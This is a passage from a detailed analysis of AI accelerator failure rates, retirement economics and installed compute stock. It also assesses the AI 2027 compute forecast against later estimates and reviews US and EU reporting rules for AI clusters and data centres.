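Other reports give a failure rate of 9% a year, based on a different count. Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, included only the 148 interruptions attributed to faulty GPUs and the 72 attributed to their main memory. These 220 interruptions amount to 9% of the GPUs per year. Epoch AI's count of 268 also includes faults in other GPU components and amounts to 11% a year.

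*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's own paper, gives a third figure, attributing 58.7% of the 419 unexpected interruptions to GPUs, which would be 246. The difference seems to come from the line for faulty GPUs in Meta's table. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* and online notes by Glenn Lockwood both reproduce that line as 148 interruptions, or 30.1%. But 148 is 35.3% of 419, and 30.1% would be 126. The difference of 22 equals the gap between 268 and 246.

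None of these figures is a retirement rate, because an interruption means only that the training job stopped. Meta had to intervene significantly by hand only three times, and automated systems handled the other interruptions. They could restart the job on other machines while technicians checked the faulty one, whose GPU might need a reset, repair or replacement. Meta's paper doesn't report how many GPUs never returned to service.

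Data from the 54-day period also can't be used to estimate how long chips last, because the chips were relatively new and dividing operating time by failures assumes a constant failure rate. The same calculation on death rates among 20-year-olds would give a human lifespan of around a thousand years. Shilov expects failures to become more frequent after a year in service, but Meta's data isn't enough to check this.

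The A100's own history shows how misleading interruption counts can be. The next table converts several published rates into GPU-years per event.

| Record | GPUs | Event counted | GPU-years per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's OPT-175B training run | 992 A100s | restarts for any cause | under 1.6 |
| Meta's 1,024-GPU jobs | probably A100s | failures for any cause | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 16,384 H100s | all unexpected interruptions | 5.8 |
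| Llama 3.1 | 16,384 H100s | GPU-related, as counted by Epoch AI | 9.0 |
| CoreWeave's test | 1,024 H100s | failures for any cause | 10.3 |
| Titan | 18,688 older GPUs | two kinds of GPU failure | about 24 |

The OPT-175B row uses the more than 105 restarts in 60 days that *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports. The row below it uses the 7.9 hours between failures that *TrainMover* (2024) cites. The CoreWeave row comes from the company's own *NVIDIA H100 GPU Benchmark Results*, and CoreWeave has an interest in showing its service is reliable. If each restart had permanently removed a GPU from service, A100s would have lasted less than 1.6 years on average, and few would be left to rent today.

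The lower rates for H100s may not be due to better hardware. The tests counted different events, and operators have learned to avoid or work around many faults. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* also cites research that found memory errors 3.2 times as frequent on an H100 as on an A100.

### Newer fleet records

Failure rates from more recent clusters include failures that can be repaired. IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month on its AI systems, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), or 24–60 failures per 100 units over a year. Many of them required repair by the vendor, which took the hardware out of service for some time, but repaired hardware can return to use.

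The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs whose daily failure rate fell from 2% to 0.1% after engineers dealt with recurring faults. Even 0.1% a day is about 37% a year. According to the report, machines that have failed before are more likely to fail again, even after repair. A few machines can therefore account for many of the failures, and removing them may greatly lower the failure rate while barely changing capacity.

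*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes. That is 17.5% per GPU per year, almost exactly the rate of all unexpected interruptions in the Llama run. If the estimate comes from that run, it includes software bugs and network faults as well as broken GPUs.

Cui and colleagues examined 855 days of logs from Delta, which show more clearly what happens after an error. Errors in the connections between GPUs occurred every 6.9 hours on average across the system, or about 3,000 times in total. That is more than two errors per GPU, yet about a third of the affected jobs finished successfully. Resetting the GPU or rebooting the machine clears many kinds of error. A100s and H100s also have spare rows of memory that can replace faulty ones, and Delta's engineers replace a GPU if this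 kind of repair repeatedly fails.

Each of Delta's GPU machines was available 99.5% of the time, so brief faults removed only about 0.5% of capacity on average, even though there were more errors than GPUs. Faults affect large training jobs much more, because one failed machine can stop all the others. In simulations, Cui and colleagues found that such jobs would need 5–20% extra capacity to compensate. This spare capacity counts as installed, but it doesn't increase the job's normal speed.

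None of these records shows how many A100s in a large fleet failed permanently between purchase and removal. The permanent failure rate is probably far below the interruption rates. Titan's 4% a year is the nearest measured figure, but it comes from older GPUs with a known defect.

### When to replace a working chip

When electricity and space are plentiful, an owner can add new chips beside a working old one, so the old chip leaves only when:

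old rent < old running cost

When power is scarce, the old chip also takes up electricity that a newer chip could use. Replacement then pays when:

(new rent − new running cost − new purchase cost) ÷ new power > (old rent − old running cost) ÷ old power

All amounts are per chip and per hour, with the new chip's purchase cost spread over its expected life. They exclude the price already paid for the old chip. If the owner could sell the old chip, the cost of keeping it includes its loss in resale value.

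The table applies this to an A100 and a GB200, assuming that customers pay for 80% of the hours, electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and the PUE is 1.4. An A100 is rated at about 400 W, and its IT power is about 830 W if its servers and switches add the same proportion as an H100's. A GB200 needs 2,090 W and costs about $37,200, or 85 cents an hour over five years. The last column gives the A100 rent below which replacement pays.

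| GB200 rent per hour | GB200 surplus per kW of IT power | Break-even A100 rent |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $0.60 | $0.77 |
| $4.50 | $1.18 | $1.37 |
| $6.00 | $1.75 | $1.96 |
| $11.50 | $3.86 | $4.15 |

If Blackwells rented for $3 an hour in 2025, as Epoch AI assumed, an owner should have kept A100s that rented for $1.35. At those prices, an A100 brought in slightly more revenue per kilowatt than a GB200, even before subtracting the GB200's purchase cost. The calculation leaves out staff, interest, the rest of the new server and the cost of rebuilding the hall, most of which make replacement less attractive.

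The answer changes if new chips become much more expensive to rent. Google agreed to pay SpaceX the equivalent of about $11.50 an hour per GPU, if the GPUs are Blackwells. At that rent, an owner without spare power should replace A100s unless each earns more than $4.15 an hour. A 50% increase from the December 2025 price would bring A100 rents only to about $2. One contract doesn't set the market price, and the owner would also have to find GB200s to buy. But owners may retire old chips even when rents for them are rising, if rents for new chips rise more.

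The case for replacement is stronger for a developer that uses its own chips, because their value to the developer depends on how much work they do. Per kilowatt, a GB200 provides about 3.2 times as many H100e as an A100. Under the same assumptions about purchase cost and power, but with the chips in constant use, replacement pays if the developer values an H100e-hour at more than about 50 cents. OpenAI paid roughly $1.70 per H100e-hour in 2025. A cloud company may therefore have good reason to keep A100s that a developer with the same power limit would remove, so AWS's decision to keep its A100s is a poor guide to what the owners of private clusters will do.

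Estimates of how much more efficient new chips are vary widely. Princeton CITP cites an index that rates Blackwells as roughly 25 times as efficient as H100s. Goedecke repeats a comparison in which a B100, another Blackwell chip, does five times the work of an A100 using twice the power, or only 2.5 times as much work per watt. The right figure depends on the AI model and how it is run. For a rented chip, these ratios matter only if customers pay more for the added efficiency.

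### Is three years the limit?

The claim that data-centre GPUs last one to three years comes from an anonymous source, described as an AI architect at Google's parent company, whom an investor quoted on social media. Shilov reported it in 2024 but couldn't verify the person's identity. Goedecke traced the quotation to what looks like a paid interview with an expert service and argues that such interviews reward confident answers. The architect offered a judgement about chips in heavy use but gave no failure data.

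The A100's history does not fit a three-year physical maximum on GPU life. According to the table of Ampere capacity, owners had installed over four-fifths of the generation's peak capacity by the end of 2022. If no GPU lasted longer than three years, all of that would have been gone by the end of 2025. A100s were still on the rental market in December 2025, and in 2026 AWS said it had kept its working A100s and CoreWeave raised prices for its own. Titan doesn't support a three-year maximum either, since most of its GPUs in well-cooled positions ran for six years.

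Three years is still a possible economic lifespan for an A100. The break-even table shows that the lifespan depends on rents, power and each owner's alternatives, so no single number applies to every A100. There is also less evidence about A100s more than five years old, because most entered service in 2021 and 2022. If the failure rate rises sharply after six years, that would only now be starting to show.

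### What happens after removal

A GPU removed from its rack may return to the installed stock if its owner can repair it. *SIGMA* (2025), a report on a cluster of new AI accelerators, describes how engineers cut the time to return a faulty machine to service from 55.5 to 5.0 hours. That time covers detecting the fault and checking the machine before reuse, but not the supplier's repair work, which the report identifies as the main bottleneck.

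Owners can also store working GPUs as spares or move them to other positions. Titan's operators sometimes swapped GPUs between locations, so an analyst with only a record of positions could mistake a move for a retirement and a new purchase. Ostrouchov and colleagues published a history of each Titan GPU by serial number, with its location, failures and time in service, so an analyst can see when a GPU left a position and whether it later appeared elsewhere in the machine.

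Once a GPU leaves the owner's site, the public trail mostly ends.

| Step | Effect on the owner's installed stock | Most useful record | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset or reboot | none, apart from brief downtime | error and job logs | studies of a few systems |
| Repair | falls until the GPU returns | repair ticket with serial number | overall failure or repair rates |
| Storage as a spare | falls until the owner installs it again | inventory by serial number | Titan's service history, for one machine |
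| Resale | transfer out | invoice with serial numbers | some prices, few quantities |
| Recycling or destruction | retirement | contractor's disposal record | no known count of A100s |

Prices for used chips are easier to find than sales volumes. Epoch AI estimates from anecdotal reports that A100s and H100s sold for about half their original price two years after release. If prices kept falling by 30% a year, an A100 that cost $12,500 would be worth about $2,100 after five years. Selling it would bring in less than three months' rent at the December 2025 price, so resale is a weak reason to remove a chip that still has customers.

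A price also doesn't show where the chip went. Even counting chips as retired once they reach a recycler can overstate retirement, because the recycler may resell the ones that work. For an ordinary count of capacity, the useful record is what finally happened to each chip, tracked by serial number. An agreement that required chips to be destroyed would also need proof of their destruction.

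## The AI 2027 compute forecast and what retirement does to projections

Most of today's AI chips are too new for anyone to know when they will leave service, so a forecast of capacity has to assume a lifespan. AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, assumes one. Its supplement on chips, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projected that the world's stock would grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027.

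### How the forecast reaches 100 million

That is growth of about 2.25 times a year. Dean gets this rate by multiplying yearly growth of 1.35 times in chip efficiency by 1.65 times in chip production. Efficiency here means computing power per unit area of silicon, not per watt. The 1.35 continues a historical trend, and Dean checks it against Nvidia's plans. He expects Rubin to be six times as fast as an H100 with 2.4 times as much silicon, which is a 2.5-fold gain per unit area in three years.

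Dean bases his production forecast on two bottlenecks in the supply chain: the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory, and the high-bandwidth memory itself. He expects suppliers to double both each year, but divides by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make, so production grows about 1.65 times a year. Silicon wafers were not a constraint, since AI chips used at most 3% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the main manufacturer, in 2023. Dean expects wafers to become the bottleneck after 2027 and slow production growth to about 1.25 times a year.

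The first four rows of the table are Dean's, and the last follows from them.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon produced, in H100-sized chips | 3M | 5.5M | 9M | 16M | 25M |
| Performance per area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Production, H100e | 2M | 5M | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| Stock at year-end, H100e | 4M | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |
| Implied retirements, H100e | 0 | 0.5M | 1.5M | 3M | 0 |

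### Retirement in the forecast

Dean mentions retirement only in a footnote, assuming that chips are usable for roughly four years. Another footnote puts the stock before 2023 at about 2 million H100e. The table implies that 5 million H100e are retired by the end of 2027. If chips lasted exactly four years, 4 million would be retired by then, the 2 million from before 2023 and the 2 million produced in 2023. Half of those retirements would fall in 2027, when the table has none. Rounding could account for most of these differences.

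The forecast for 2027 would be similar with almost any plausible chip lifespan. With Dean's production figures, the stock at the end of that year is 105 million H100e if no chip ever retires, 101 million if chips last four years, 96 million if they last three, and 85 million if they last two.

Actual sales suggest the same. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* lists about 148,000 A100s for the first quarter of 2022, excluding January. These chips, equivalent to 47,000 H100e, turned four in early 2026. Their compute is about 1% of the 4.5 million H100e that all designers sold in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's figures.

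Retirements affect the forecast's power figures about twice as much as its H100e figures. Dean's total of 62 GW for 2027 can be reproduced by counting each year's new chips at that year's power per H100e and subtracting retired chips at the 2023 rate of 1,300 W per H100e. Without retirements, the power total would be about 69 GW, or 10% higher, while the H100e total would be 5% higher.

### The forecast against later estimates

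Dean's figures and Epoch AI's sales count are easier to compare than their descriptions suggest. Dean converts chips to H100e by total processing performance, which is operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For chips with fast 8-bit arithmetic, the two methods agree. A chip without 8-bit support counts about twice as much under Dean's definition, because Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed without doubling it. Dean also leaves out chips less than about a quarter as efficient as an H100. The A100 just meets this threshold.

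The two estimates also happen to exclude the same old chips. At the end of 2025, a four-year life leaves only chips made since the start of 2022, when Epoch AI's database begins. The remaining difference is that Dean includes chips designed by Meta and Microsoft. Epoch AI leaves out these and some others, which it guesses make up less than 10% of the total.

On that basis, Dean's forecast of 18 million H100e for the end of 2025 was 10–20% too low. Epoch AI counts about 20 million, or up to 22 million with the omitted chips. Deliveries are the fairer comparison because Dean builds his totals from production and doesn't mention a deployment lag. If by "available" he meant running in a data centre, the forecast was too high, because Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million H100e were operating.

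The gap comes from production in 2025, which Dean put at 11 million H100e and which was about 13.3 million based on Epoch AI's figures. Both totals for 2024 are roughly 5 million.

The world total has probably stayed ahead of the forecast since then. Epoch AI found that 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, apparently the year to mid-2026, which implies a total of about 31 million H100e at that date. Interpolating Dean's forecast gives 27 million for the same date. Extrapolating Epoch AI's sales series puts the total at 40 million around the end of September 2026, three months earlier than Dean expected.

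The forecast did much worse on power. Dean expected AI data centres to need 15 GW at the end of 2025, but Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, puts capacity at about 30 GW at the start of 2026. Dean's figure of 750 W per H100e for 2025 is close to the rating of the chips alone, and servers, networks and cooling roughly double that. Checking the forecast only in gigawatts would wrongly suggest that the world had built twice as much compute as Dean predicted.

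### Who gets the compute

Dean divides the stock once by owner and once by user. He expects the leading developer, with OpenAI as a stand-in, to raise its share of the world's compute from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027. Over the same period, he expects frontier AI work at Google to go from 6% to 16% and xAI from 2% to 12%, while other American users fall from 23% to 11%. (As an owner, xAI gets only 9%, although Dean assumes that it uses only its own chips.) Developers gain share by renting or buying more of the new chips than others do, and Google and Meta also repurpose chips that now run search, advertising and recommendations. These gains in share do not add to the world's stock.

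The next table compares the forecast for individual companies at the end of 2025 with Epoch AI's estimates. The forecast figures for owners are Dean's figures for the end of 2024 plus his projected purchases for 2025. The OpenAI figure is the 9% share he gives the leading developer around the end of 2025.

| Company | Forecast | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, as user | 1.6M H100e | 1.7M H100e |
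| Google, as owner | 4.0M | 5.0M |
| Meta, as owner | 2.7M | 2.3M |
| xAI, as owner and user | 1.5M | 0.6M |

Dean's estimate was close for OpenAI and far too high for xAI. He based the xAI figure on the company's announced plan to spend around $30 billion on AI servers that year, while he scaled the other owners' estimates from their past spending and announced budgets. He also expected Google's share of the world's chips to fall from 21% to 18% by 2027. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, the share was about 25% at the end of 2025.

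His assumption that Google will devote 90% of its compute to frontier AI by 2027, up from about 30%, also looks doubtful. In February 2026, as Epoch AI notes, Google said that just over half of its machine-learning compute would go to its cloud business that year, and much of that compute serves outside customers.

### Production growth and stock growth

Dean derives a growth factor of 2.25 for yearly production, then applies it to the stock, although the two have been growing at different rates. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 additions grew 2.7-fold while the stock tripled.

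Applying the growth rate to yearly additions instead of the total stock makes a difference even over two years. If the stock grows 2.25 times a year from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, it reaches 101 million at the end of 2027. If yearly additions grow at that rate instead, from 13.3 million in 2025, the stock reaches 117 million before retirements. The difference of 16 million is larger than the effect of shortening the chip life from four years to three in Dean's forecast.

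The difference is greatest when growth stops. In the example below, every chip lasts exactly four years and there are no chips before year 1. Purchases grow 3.3-fold a year, the average rate that *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* gives for 2022 onwards, then stay flat from year 4. Computing power is in arbitrary units.

| Year | Gross additions | Retirements | Net additions | Closing stock | Cumulative purchases |
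|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 10.9 | 0 | 10.9 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| 4 | 35.9 | 0 | 35.9 | 51.1 | 51.1 |
| 5 | 35.9 | 1.0 | 34.9 | 86.0 | 87.0 |
| 6 | 35.9 | 3.3 | 32.6 | 118.6 | 122.9 |
| 7 | 35.9 | 10.9 | 25.0 | 143.6 | 158.8 |
| 8 | 35.9 | 35.9 | 0 | 143.6 | 194.7 |

Net additions fall from 34.9 to zero between years 5 and 8, although purchases never fall. The stock still almost triples after purchases stop growing, so a slowdown in chip sales takes years to show fully in installed capacity. An analyst who ignored retirements would overestimate the stock by 1% in year 5 and 36% in year 8.

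Buying the same amount of computing power every year takes less money as chips improve. Epoch AI notes that chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If the buyers in the example instead kept their budget at its year-4 level and got 30% more computing power for it every year, they would buy 102.5 units in year 8. Net additions that year would be 66.6, and the stock would be 289, twice the table's figure.

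Dean's own expectations for the years after 2027 imply a milder slowdown. If silicon production grows 1.25-fold a year and efficiency 1.35-fold, additions in H100e grow about 1.7-fold a year. The next table extends his forecast at those rates, assuming that chips last four years. Its last row assumes that the power new chips use per H100e falls by a factor of 1.26 each year, a trend Dean takes from Epoch AI.

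| | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross additions, H100e | 101M | 171M | 288M | 487M |
| Retirements, H100e | 5M | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| Retirements as a share of additions, in H100e | 5% | 6% | 9% | 12% |
| Retirements as a share of additions, in power | 11% | 14% | 22% | 31% |

The assumption about chip life, given in a footnote, hardly affects the forecast for 2027 but would be one of the main assumptions in a forecast of power demand for 2031.

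### Adding a power limit

In the slowdown example, chips leave only at age four. Owners who can't get more electricity have to remove working chips to power new ones. Suppose the owners have no spare power at the end of year 4, each year's chips do 1.26 times as much computing per unit of power as the previous year's, and the owners remove the oldest chips first.

In year 5, the 35.9 units of new chips need about half of the available power. Freeing that power means retiring every chip from years 1 to 3 and a fifth of the year-4 chips. This removes 22.7 units, so the net addition is 13.2 units instead of 34.9.

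| Year | Removals | Net additions with power limit | Closing stock with power limit | Closing stock without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.7 | 13.2 | 64.3 | 86.0 |
| 6 | 22.6 | 13.3 | 77.6 | 118.6 |
| 7 | 21.1 | 14.8 | 92.4 | 143.6 |
| 8 | 17.9 | 18.0 | 110.3 | 143.6 |

The last of the year-4 chips are retired in year 7, so none reaches the age of four. Cumulative purchases now overstate the stock by 77% in year 8. But net additions no longer fall to zero, because each new chip is more efficient than the one it replaces. If efficiency stopped improving, net additions would be zero once chips were using all the available power.

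The example assumes that owners make every swap. But the comparison of A100 and GB200 rents showed that in 2025 an owner renting out old chips would often have done better to keep them. Owners who kept their old chips would buy fewer new ones or store the new ones until they had power, so a forecast based on production would count capacity that nobody could run.

Power has not been a fixed limit so far. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, found that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Most of the growth in computing capacity at the largest sites therefore came from more power, and the rest from more efficient chips.

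### What depends on the stock and what on its allocation

Dean calculates the size of a training run from the world's stock in several steps:

training compute = world stock × developer's share × share used for training × speed per H100e × time × utilisation

Agent-1 is the scenario's fictional model trained between July 2025 and February 2026. For this model, the first three terms are 18 million H100e, 9% and 40%, which multiply to about 650,000 H100e. At an H100's 16-bit speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and 30% utilisation, eight months of training on that compute takes about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, which is Dean's figure.

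The stock limits how large the run can be, but an error in either share changes the result just as much. The chips also have to be connected, and the largest single data centre had about 300,000 H100e in June 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a run on this scale would have had to use several sites. Dean thought developers might spread their largest runs over two or three sites. Retirements affect the size of the largest run least, because developers do their largest runs mostly on recent chips.

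How much research a developer can do and how many customers it can serve depend heavily on how it allocates its compute. The table applies Dean's allocation percentages to the leading developer's total compute, which he expects to rise from an average of 250,000 H100e in 2024 to 15 million in the last quarter of 2027.

| Use | 2024 | Late 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 100,000 H100e (40%) | 3.0M H100e (20%) | 30-fold |
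| Research experiments | 10,000 (4%) | 5.3M (35%) | 525-fold |
| Serving customers | 83,000 (33%) | 2.0M (13%) | 24-fold |
| All uses | 250,000 | 15M | 60-fold |

Compute for experiments grows nine times as much as the total because Dean expects AI systems to do most of the research by then and to need far more experiments. He calls these percentages a best guess rather than an informed forecast. To estimate how many AI research agents the developer could run, he uses memory bandwidth instead of H100e, since bandwidth usually limits how fast a chip can run a finished model.

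The early evidence on allocation is mixed. Dean expected the leading developer to use 30% of its compute to serve customers in 2025, but Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users. That left about 50% for other uses instead of 70%, a shortfall of more than a quarter. An error about retirements could not plausibly have changed OpenAI's research capacity that much in 2025. Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026 was closer to the forecast, with 27% for paying customers against Dean's 28% for that year.

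*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the scenario's creators at AI Futures Project, similarly judged compute growth to be mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Its best guess, though a very uncertain one, was that no leading developer had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. If that is right, developers had roughly the chips the scenario projected and used them for something other than one very large run.

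### Forecasts made in 2026

Forecasters in 2026 mostly expect growth to slow, but disagree about when and why. Europe 2031 projects that annual growth will fall from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031 because of a shortage of EUV lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Dean expected packaging and memory to be the constraint until 2027 and wafers afterwards, so the two forecasts agree about the later years.

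Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that computing capacity would grow two- to threefold that year. Europe 2031 gives a lower rate, but it takes the slowdown from Epoch AI's data on chip power rather than H100 equivalents. If chip performance per watt keeps improving by a factor of 1.26 a year, Epoch AI's range is equivalent to 1.6- to 2.4-fold growth in power, which includes Europe 2031's figure. Likewise, 1.25-fold growth in power in 2031 would be nearly 1.6-fold growth in H100 equivalents.

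The forecasts of total power around 2030 differ by more than a factor of two.

| Forecast | Global AI power |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | 435 GW by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 update | 300 GW by 2030 |
| Europe 2031, 2026 | about 370 GW by 2031 |
| Bain, 2025 | 200 GW by 2030 |

The 2026 update comes from an earlier draft by Europe 2031, which extended it by a year to get 373 GW. The 435 GW figure requires power to grow 1.9-fold a year from Dean's 62 GW in 2027, which is hard to reconcile with his expectation that chip production would slow. The lowest figure comes from Bain's *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power* (2025), which estimates how much computing the world could require, not how much manufacturers can supply.

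Europe 2031 checks its forecast against the number of EUV machines. If half of the machines' capacity went to AI chips, they could produce 390–430 GW of AI compute between 2026 and 2031. Europe 2031 concludes that a stock of 373 GW is possible, but it compares that stock with cumulative production without counting the production needed to replace retired chips. The table shows how much production it would take to grow the stock from 30 GW at the beginning of 2026 to 373 GW at the end of 2031. The last two rows also assume that the stock doubles in 2026 and again in 2027.

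| Chip life | Production needed, 2026–2031 |
|---|---|
| No retirements | 343 GW |
| Six years | 373 GW |
| Five years | about 400 GW |
| Four years | about 460 GW |

If chips last four years, the forecast requires more of them than this limit allows. It could still come true if AI chips used more than half of EUV capacity, but the margin that Europe 2031 describes exists only if chips last about five years or longer.

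Construction times are another reason to expect slower growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates one to two years to build a data centre, two to three for a very large one or a power plant, and four to five for a new cutting-edge chip factory. As projects get larger, investors must commit money longer before they know whether there will be demand.

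Forecasts differ on when AI spending will reach $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach that rate during 2026, and Dean forecast it for 2027. The research firm IDC expects AI infrastructure investment to pass $1 trillion by 2029, up from $318 billion in 2025, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. Part of the gap probably comes from what each total includes, but the growth rates also differ. Hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing about 70% a year, while IDC's figures imply about 33%. If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, the compute added annually would grow 2.2-fold a year at the faster rate and 1.7-fold at the slower. If chips last four years and growth is steady, retirements would eventually be about 4% of additions at the faster rate and 11% at the slower.

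It is also unclear where that money will come from. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that the five largest hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. In an August case study of Anthropic, it nevertheless concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Epoch AI expects the difficulty to come later, when OpenAI and Anthropic can no longer grow much by taking over other users' share of compute. Quadrupling their compute each year would then require global AI spending to more than double annually from about $1 trillion, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

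## Reporting duties in United States and European Union law

Forecasters have to guess how many chips are running and how long they will last, but a government can require companies to report this information. In 2024 the United States proposed quarterly reports on the largest AI computing clusters, but these never became routine. Data centres in the European Union began filing yearly reports the same year. That scheme is in force and covers power, energy and water use, but it does not count AI chips.

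### The American order of October 2023

In October 2023, the White House issued Executive Order 14110 on AI, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster". The reports had to cover each cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

Until Commerce set its own threshold, the order covered any cluster that had its machines in a single data centre, a network running at over 100 gigabits per second, and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

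The order did not specify the precision of those operations, and chips run faster at lower precision. At the 8-bit speed used to define H100e, the reporting threshold equals about 50,500 H100s. An H100 runs half as fast at 16-bit precision, so the threshold rises to about 101,000. Colossus 1, which opened with 100,000 H100s in September 2024, was almost twice the threshold if measured at 8-bit precision but 1% below it at 16-bit.

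### The proposed rule of September 2024

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a draft of the detailed rule in the Federal Register (2024). It would have applied to American citizens, permanent residents, companies and their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the draft's thresholds for AI models and clusters.

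The draft kept the figure of 10²⁰ operations per second but raised the network speed to 300 gigabits per second. It also dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre, so several buildings with fast enough links could count as one cluster. The threshold still applied to each cluster, not to a company's total. By the 8-bit measure, a company with ten unconnected clusters of 40,000 H100s would not have had to report any of its 400,000 H100e.

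Each quarter, a company would have had to email BIS if it had acquired, developed or come into possession of a large cluster, or planned to within six months. BIS would then have sent questions for the company to answer within 30 days. Companies that failed to comply would have risked civil and criminal penalties, according to *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, a summary by the law firm Hinckley Allen.

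The draft listed topics that BIS had to ask about, all concerning AI models, such as their security and safety tests. The list omitted the location and computing power of clusters, although the order had required both. BIS could have added them, because the list was only a minimum.

Including plans would also have made the notices hard to add up. If a company planned in April to acquire a cluster on 20 September, the cluster would appear in its April and July notices as a plan and in its October notice as an acquisition. Anyone who added the three notices together would count the cluster three times.

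### Sales, shutdowns and reuse

The draft did not require a company to give notice when it sold a cluster, shut it down or used it for other work. After reporting a cluster, a company with nothing new to report would have confirmed this in each of the next seven quarters and then stopped filing.

| Event | Quarterly filing | What BIS would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Owner sells the whole cluster to an American company | seller reports no new activity, buyer reports an acquisition | a cluster has appeared, but not that another company gave it up |
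| Owner sells the chips in small lots | owner reports no new activity | nothing |
| Owner shuts the cluster down | owner reports no new activity | nothing |
| Owner moves the cluster from training to serving users | owner reports no new activity | nothing |

The operative text of BIS's draft rule required companies only to report new activities or confirm that there were none. The introduction more broadly described reports of "additions, updates, or changes" to earlier information, which could include a sale or shutdown. BIS could have asked about disposals in follow-up questions, but it would have sent those only after a company reported something new.

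It would also have been unclear who had to report rented clusters, because the draft did not define "possession". If a developer rented an entire cluster, both the owner and the developer might have reported it, and BIS would have needed to match the two reports to avoid counting the same chips twice.

### What happened after January 2025

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, he signed another order telling agencies to review what they had done under the revoked one. The proposed rule was still on Commerce's list of planned regulations in September 2025, at the "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025).

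The proposed rule's formal status since then is unclear. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a law firm's summary of Commerce's 2026 agenda, lists it as neither pending nor withdrawn. The omission proves little, because the summary covers only rules that affect international trade. The same firm's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket* also omitted the rule in 2025, when it was still on the official list. There is no sign that BIS ever issued a final version, and a proposed rule is not legally binding.

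Before it proposed the rule, BIS collected some information through a mandatory survey, which it sent in January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning large AI models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President demand information about American industry. That power does not come from the revoked order, so a government could use it to ask about clusters again as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

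Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the order showed that such reporting is administratively workable. One survey is weak evidence for this, since BIS never collected cluster reports regularly. Ansari also points out that American and European compute rules rely on figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical check. The Defense Production Act does allow officials to inspect a company's records and premises, so BIS could have checked some reports in person.

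### Data-centre reports in the European Union

The EU's reporting duty comes from the Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out what operators must report for data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power. That is enough for about 340 H100s, so the scheme covers sites as small as about 1/150 of the American threshold by the 8-bit measure.

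Operators had to file their first reports by 15 September 2024. Since 2025, reports for the previous calendar year have been due by 15 May each year. An operator files a separate report for each site, with its name, owner, location, type and opening date. The report also covers the site's installed IT power, floor area, energy consumption, water use, waste heat, renewable energy, computing equipment and data traffic.

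Installed IT power is the combined nominal power of the servers, storage and network equipment in the computer rooms. Operators that can't determine it may instead report the largest load that the site's power and cooling systems can support, but they must state which figure they used. The alternative figure can stay the same while an operator adds or removes equipment.

If the power changes during the year, the operator reports a weighted average. Suppose a site has 100 MW until the end of September and 200 MW afterwards. The operator reports 125 MW for that year and 200 MW for the next. An analyst who read these as year-end figures would record additions of 25 MW in the first year and 75 MW in the second, although the operator installed all 100 MW in the first. Averaging also spreads a shutdown over two reports.

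### From installed power to chips

A site's installed power tells us little about its AI capacity. For example, Verizon's *Data center environmental performance public disclosure* (2026) covers a data centre near Paris that opened in July 2017 and has 764 kW of installed IT power. The table shows what that power could run, assuming the same power per chip as in earlier calculations.

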